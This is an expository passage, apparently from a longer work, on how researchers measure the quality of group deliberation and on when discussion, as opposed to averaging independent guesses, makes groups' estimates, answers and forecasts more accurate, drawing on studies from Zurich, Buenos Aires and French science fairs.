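Researchers can see whether a group member with the right answer to the four-card problem persuades the others, but in politics nobody can say who was right at the start, and the direction in which a group's opinions move is a poor measure of how well its members reasoned. People who mildly favour a ban on leaded petrol, for example, should come to favour it strongly when they learn what lead does to children. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers that split about evenly between finding that deliberation increased polarisation and finding that it reduced it.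 In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) dispute the usual view that polarising is suspicious and moderating desirable. In their Finnish experiment, people who became more extreme had much the same social, cognitive and emotional profiles as people who became more moderate.

Goyal and colleagues propose measuring whether deliberation changes the order of people's ratings. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal rate a proposal at 2, 5 and 8. If they end at 4, 5 and 6, they have moved closer together but kept their order. If they end at 5, 4 and 6, the spread is the same, but Ann now likes the proposal more than Bob does. Kendall's tau, a statistic that equals 1 when the order stays the same, falls to one third in the second case. In two large online polls about technology policy, with 6,342 and 1,529 people, those who deliberated changed places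 more than the control group on 97% and 93% of the questions. A uniform drift towards the group's view would not produce this. But careless answers would also reorder people, so the measure shows that people's ratings changed in different ways, but not why.

The Deliberative Reason Index examines people's reasons more directly. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that the more two people agree on the considerations behind an issue, the more they should agree on what to do about it. Each participant privately arranges 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", then ranks a handful of policy options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their arrangements of the statements (x) and another between their rankings of the options (y). A correlation of 1 means complete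 agreement and −1 means complete opposition. The pair's distance from perfect consistency is |x − y| / √2. Here is a hypothetical example with three people.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bob and Cal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Ann and Cal | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.57 |

Bob and Cal's disagreement makes sense because they want different things for different reasons. Ann and Cal's disagreement is harder to explain, because they see the issue in much the same way but rank the options differently. One of them may be following a slogan or a party, or may have misunderstood what an option would do. The index combines the distances for all pairs into one score for the group. Random answers would score about 0, and a higher score means more consistency, which doesn't require consensus.

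A citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, illustrates the index. Its 12 members discussed what to do with a rough track through the Daintree rainforest, with options from paving it to closing it. At first they agreed fairly well on the considerations but not on what to do, and the group scored −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by campaigners on both sides. After deliberating, the jury scored 0.49, because members who saw the issue alike now mostly wanted the same thing.

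The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied. In a Swedish study with a control group, it rose in both groups that deliberated but not among people who only answered the survey twice. The strongest influence was group building, which gave members time at the start to get to know one another and, in the more thorough versions, to write their own rules for the discussion. It helped most with complex issues. Longer forums did no better, and on complex issues the prospect of influencing policy seemed to do harm. The researchers suspect that people then start to bargain. Members of a 2004 assembly on British Columbia's voting system, for example, came under pressure towards the end to join a consensus, because a consensus would carry more weight in the referendum that followed.

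Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the score, because people who give way on the options without changing their view of the considerations become less consistent. If people conform on both, however, the score goes up. The researchers reply that pairs who still disagreed on both also became more consistent, and that members filled in the surveys privately.

A one-sided pool of arguments is harder to rule out. If a like-minded group learns the same eleven arguments for a treaty and all its members conclude that they want it, they will score well no matter which arguments they haven't heard. The index measures whether conclusions fit considerations, not whether the considerations are true or complete, so the balanced briefing has to help ensure that they are.

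The score also depends on who is left to answer the survey. The analysis covers 387 of the 722 people who took part in the forums. In one forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics left when they realised their views would not prevail, and the group's score then improved. To find out whether the discussion had improved anyone's reasoning, researchers would have to compare the earlier and later answers of the people who stayed.

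## Small groups estimating numbers

When a group estimates a number, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, anyone can measure how far each member is from the truth, which nobody can do when citizens discuss refugees or the minimum wage. But the group's estimate after discussion has to be judged against the average of its members' separate guesses.

That average can be very accurate. In 1907 the English scientist Francis Galton reported on a competition at a farmers' fair to guess the weight of an ox, which drew 784 entries according to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds, and Delaware Public Media notes that the median guess was nine pounds off.

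### The case for keeping people apart

Suppose three people guess 80, 100 and 150, and the true value is 110. Their errors of −30, −10 and +40 cancel, so the average is right. If they then discuss their guesses and all change them to 100, the average is 10 too low.

| | Before talking | After talking |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 80, 100, 150 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Average guess | 110 | 100 |
| Individual error (mean squared distance from the truth) | 867 | 100 |
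| Diversity (mean squared distance from the average guess) | 867 | 0 |
| Squared error of the average guess | 0 | 100 |

Two people are now much closer to the truth, and nobody is further from it. But the group's answer has gone from right to wrong, and an outsider sees three people who agree.

The last three rows are related by the diversity prediction theorem. For any set of guesses, the squared error of the average equals the individual error minus the diversity. Talking therefore improves the average only if it reduces individual error by more than it reduces diversity. Here the average got worse because the group moved towards one person whose guess was too low. Losing diversity isn't harmful in itself. If all three had moved to 110, diversity would also have fallen to zero, but the average would still be right.

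*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in Zurich on what happens when people see one another's numbers but no reasons. In groups of twelve, 144 students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question five times. Between answers, the students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on two others, and nothing about the others' answers on the remaining two. They earned money for coming close to the truth and nothing for agreeing.

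When the students could see other people's estimates, their own converged, but their collective answer did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, which makes the range a worse guide for anyone relying on the group. Yet the students became more confident than when they saw no one else's estimates.

Unlike in the example with three guesses, the collective answer improved slightly, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to their questions, on which most students guessed too low but a few guessed far too high. For example, Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006, and the median first guess was 170, but the mean was 838. Seeing a mean that was too high led students with low guesses to move up towards the truth. The researchers measured the group's answer with the geometric mean, in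 which a guess ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. For the murder question, the geometric mean was 174.

Diversity fell sharply and the collective error did not rise, so by the theorem individuals must have become more accurate on average. Seeing the numbers helped the individual students, but it made their agreement look like better evidence than it was. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, argue that people who agree tend to be more accurate if they made their estimates independently and without a shared bias, but the Zurich students' later estimates were no longer independent.

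The philosopher Miriam Solomon had argued more broadly in 2006 that combining people's separate judgments is often better than having them deliberate to a consensus, because deliberation often leads to groupthink and suppresses dissent. She thought dissent was valuable mainly because dissenters hold data that would be lost in reaching a consensus, and less because it starts a debate.

Two replies accept part of this. *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork* falls between Solomon's pessimism and the optimism of philosophers who see deliberation as the basis of scientific objectivity, and examines how small research teams work in practice. *Collaborative Research, Deliberation, and Innovation* (2014) argues that agreement across a scientific specialty doesn't come from deliberation, but that groupthink is a threat to a team that has to think of alternatives.

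Combining separate judgments can also lose information, as a vote by the committee choosing a school librarian would have. Solomon's argument is strongest when each person's number already reflects what they know and nobody needs anyone else's facts to interpret their own.

### Five thousand people in Buenos Aires

Unlike the students in Zurich, who could not explain their numbers, the participants in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) could talk to each other. In September 2015 one of the researchers, Mariano Sigman, asked the audience at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. The 5,180 participants had 20 seconds to answer each question alone. They then formed groups of five, with a sixth person to write down the answers, and had one minute to agree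 on an answer to each of four of the questions. Afterward, they answered all eight again alone.

The average of all the first answers had an error 52% lower than that of individual answers. But the average of just four group answers, from 20 people, had an error 49% lower than the average of the first answers of 1,400 people. Revised individual answers also improved, by 31%. On the questions that groups hadn't discussed, averages of the second answers were less than 3% better than averages of the first, so answering a second time explains little of the gain.

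The 1,400 people were the members of the 280 groups, out of more than 900, that handed in complete papers. Tom Stafford, a psychologist who worked on the DeliData chats, considers such losses very hard to avoid at a live event (Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*). A more important limit may be that Navajas and colleagues compared the groups with the crowd's ordinary mean after removing extreme answers. The ordinary mean had done badly in Zurich, so the crowd's median might have been harder to beat.

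### Why four groups can beat a crowd

A single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first guesses. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups.

They attribute this to two changes. The group answers were less biased than the averages of first guesses, meaning they leaned less to one side of the truth. But discussion also made answers vary more from group to group. Averaging removes variation but not a bias that everybody shares.

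Suppose people guess a tower's height 20 metres too low on average, and the averages of five silent guesses have a standard deviation of 15 metres. Suppose also that groups that talk are only 10 metres too low on average, but their answers have a standard deviation of 23 metres. The expected squared error is the square of the average error, plus the variance of a single group's answer divided by the number of group answers averaged.

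| Number of fives averaged | Five silent guesses each | One agreed answer each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 629 |
| 4 | 456 | 232 |
| 280 | 401 | 102 |

One group that discusses its estimate is about as accurate as five people who don't confer. Four such groups are more accurate than 1,400 people estimating without discussion, because the larger crowd's estimate stays 20 metres too low however many people are added.

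This works only if the groups stay separate. Navajas and colleagues found that averaging revised answers from people who had each been in a different group gave an error 26% lower than averaging the same number of answers from fewer groups. Group polarisation, which made the Colorado groups more extreme, is harmless or even useful here if the groups go to different extremes.

To find out what the groups did in their minute of discussion, Navajas and colleagues tried seven simple rules for combining the first guesses, including taking the median, weighting people by confidence and following the most confident person. The groups' answers were more accurate than those any of the rules would have produced.

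In a follow-up, 100 students went through the same procedure in the laboratory and then rated, from 0 to 10, how much different methods had contributed to their agreement. They rated sharing arguments and reasoning together highest, at 7.7. They rated following the most confident speaker between 6.0 and 6.9, depending on the question, and averaging between 3.5 and 5.0. These ratings are weak evidence of how the groups agreed, since people may prefer to think that they reasoned. The follow-up also replicated the main result. The average of four groups' answers in the laboratory was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers in the auditorium.

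### Rooms full of neighbours

The Buenos Aires groups couldn't hear one another. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) tested discussion within larger crowds. At science fairs in 11 French towns, they seated 1,958 visitors in groups of 22 to 212, arranged in grids. People thought about one problem alone for about five minutes and then discussed it with their neighbours for ten, writing down an answer every minute.

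On logic problems, discussion produced better answers than any vote beforehand could have. The share of people who solved the Linda problem rose from 12% to 84%, and the share who solved a version of the bat-and-ball problem rose from 41% to 91%. The number of groups in which a majority was right rose from two to all 13. People could speak only to those seated around them, so the right answer must have spread through each room in many small conversations.

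The questions about numbers gave a more mixed result.

| | Lifts in the Empire State Building (73) | Goals in the 2010 World Cup (145) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person's error | 55, then 48 | 96, then 52 |
| Error of the group's average | Fell in all six groups | Fell in two groups, rose in two |

Nearly everyone had guessed too few lifts, so averaging could cancel little of the error, and discussion moved the whole crowd towards the truth. On the World Cup question, discussion mainly made the extreme guesses less extreme. Individuals became much more accurate, but averaging had already cancelled those errors, so the group's answer did not improve. It did not get worse either, contrary to the fear that discussion would spoil the average. Mercier and Claidière tested only two such questions and had no groups that never discussed them, although errors on these questions had not fallen while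 people were thinking alone.

### Sharing numbers or taking the problem apart

Neither experiment recorded what people said. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) repeated the Buenos Aires experiment with 125 groups of four in online chatrooms and kept the conversations. The answers groups agreed on were again more accurate than the average of the members' first guesses, with a standardised error of 0.72 compared with 1.18.

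One question was how many steps the staircase inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk has (there are 206). In one chat, members compared their guesses, which ranged from 75 to 400, and settled on 250. In another, they reasoned that the Obelisk is about as tall as a 20-storey building, allowed 10 to 15 steps per floor, and also settled on 250. Only the second group worked out a new estimate instead of relying on its members' initial guesses. The researchers call this method collective Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for estimating hard quantities by breaking them into parts he could guess.

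Ten trained readers scored every chat for both methods. Groups that broke the problem into parts more tended to be more accurate, and they hadn't started with better guesses. But the correlation with error was only −0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in error.

*Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, the 2025 version of the paper, describes in detail two further experiments that tested whether the method causes the improvement. In the first, 30 groups watched a video telling them to break the problem into parts, and 30 watched one telling them to share their guesses and combine them. The groups told to break the problem up did better (p = 0.04), but the effect was small. A random answer from these groups would be more accurate than a random answer from the others about 57% of the time. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, points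 out that 30 groups per condition are too few for a well-powered test. The experiment also had no groups without instructions, so the instruction to share guesses may have made groups do worse than they would have naturally.

In the other experiment, everyone learned to break problems into parts, but 80 people worked in groups of four and 80 worked alone, typing their reasoning into an empty chat. Both sets improved, but the groups improved more. This partly separates the effect of discussion from the benefit of putting one's reasons into words, which the study of students explaining answers to themselves did not do. But people in groups could also see three other people's guesses, and that alone made the Zurich students more accurate. It would be fairer to compare the groups with the average estimate of four people who had each broken the problem down alone.

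*Nature Communications* published the study in 2026. ScienceAlert reports the researchers' caution that they tested only numerical estimates.

### Forecasts

A forecast also has a right answer, but nobody can look it up yet. Hélène Landemore and Scott Page have argued that people should share and combine numbers when making predictions, and exchange reasons when solving problems. Forecasting experiments only partly support this division. In one, untrained citizens predicted future events better after discussing them and reaching agreement than they had alone, and the average of two agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of 100 individual ones. In another, volunteers searched the internet under time pressure to forecast real geopolitical events. As in Buenos Aires, combining the forecasts of small independent groups gave better results than using an undivided crowd.

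Reasons may help here because they break a problem into parts. Someone predicting whether a government will fall can ask how many members of its coalition would have to leave and whether any have threatened to. Forecasters who read the same news also probably share many errors, which averaging can't remove.

### When an average is enough

Averaging is enough when people's errors fall on both sides of the truth and each person has already used what they know. The World Cup question came close to meeting these conditions, and discussing it only made individuals more accurate. Averaging is also quicker than discussion, and nobody can dominate it.

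*Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* uses a mathematical model of majority voting to identify three faults that discussion can correct. A vote counts shared evidence once for each person who has it, as when fifty people have read the same newspaper article. It gives someone with excellent evidence no more weight than someone with almost none. It also misses evidence that matters only in combination, like the river and the dam in the evacuation task. In four exceptions within the model, discussion makes majorities worse, always by leading people to give widely shared evidence even more weight.

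The effect of influence also depends on whose views spread. In the example with three guesses, drifting to 100 did harm because the independent average of 110 was already right. If the true value had been 150, the three would have done better to follow the person who said 150. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether influence helped a crowd depended on how far it was concentrated in a few people and on how the first estimates were distributed.

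A group's average can become more accurate when one member's guess gets worse. If three people guess 80, 100 and 120 and the truth is 110, the average is 100. Persuading the third person to say 150 makes her guess much worse but the average exactly right. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* (2024) proposes reducing a crowd's error in roughly this way, by encouraging opinions that are wrong but different. That suits an organiser who needs only the final number, but it would be a poor way to run a discussion, because the third person ends up knowing less about the question than she did before.
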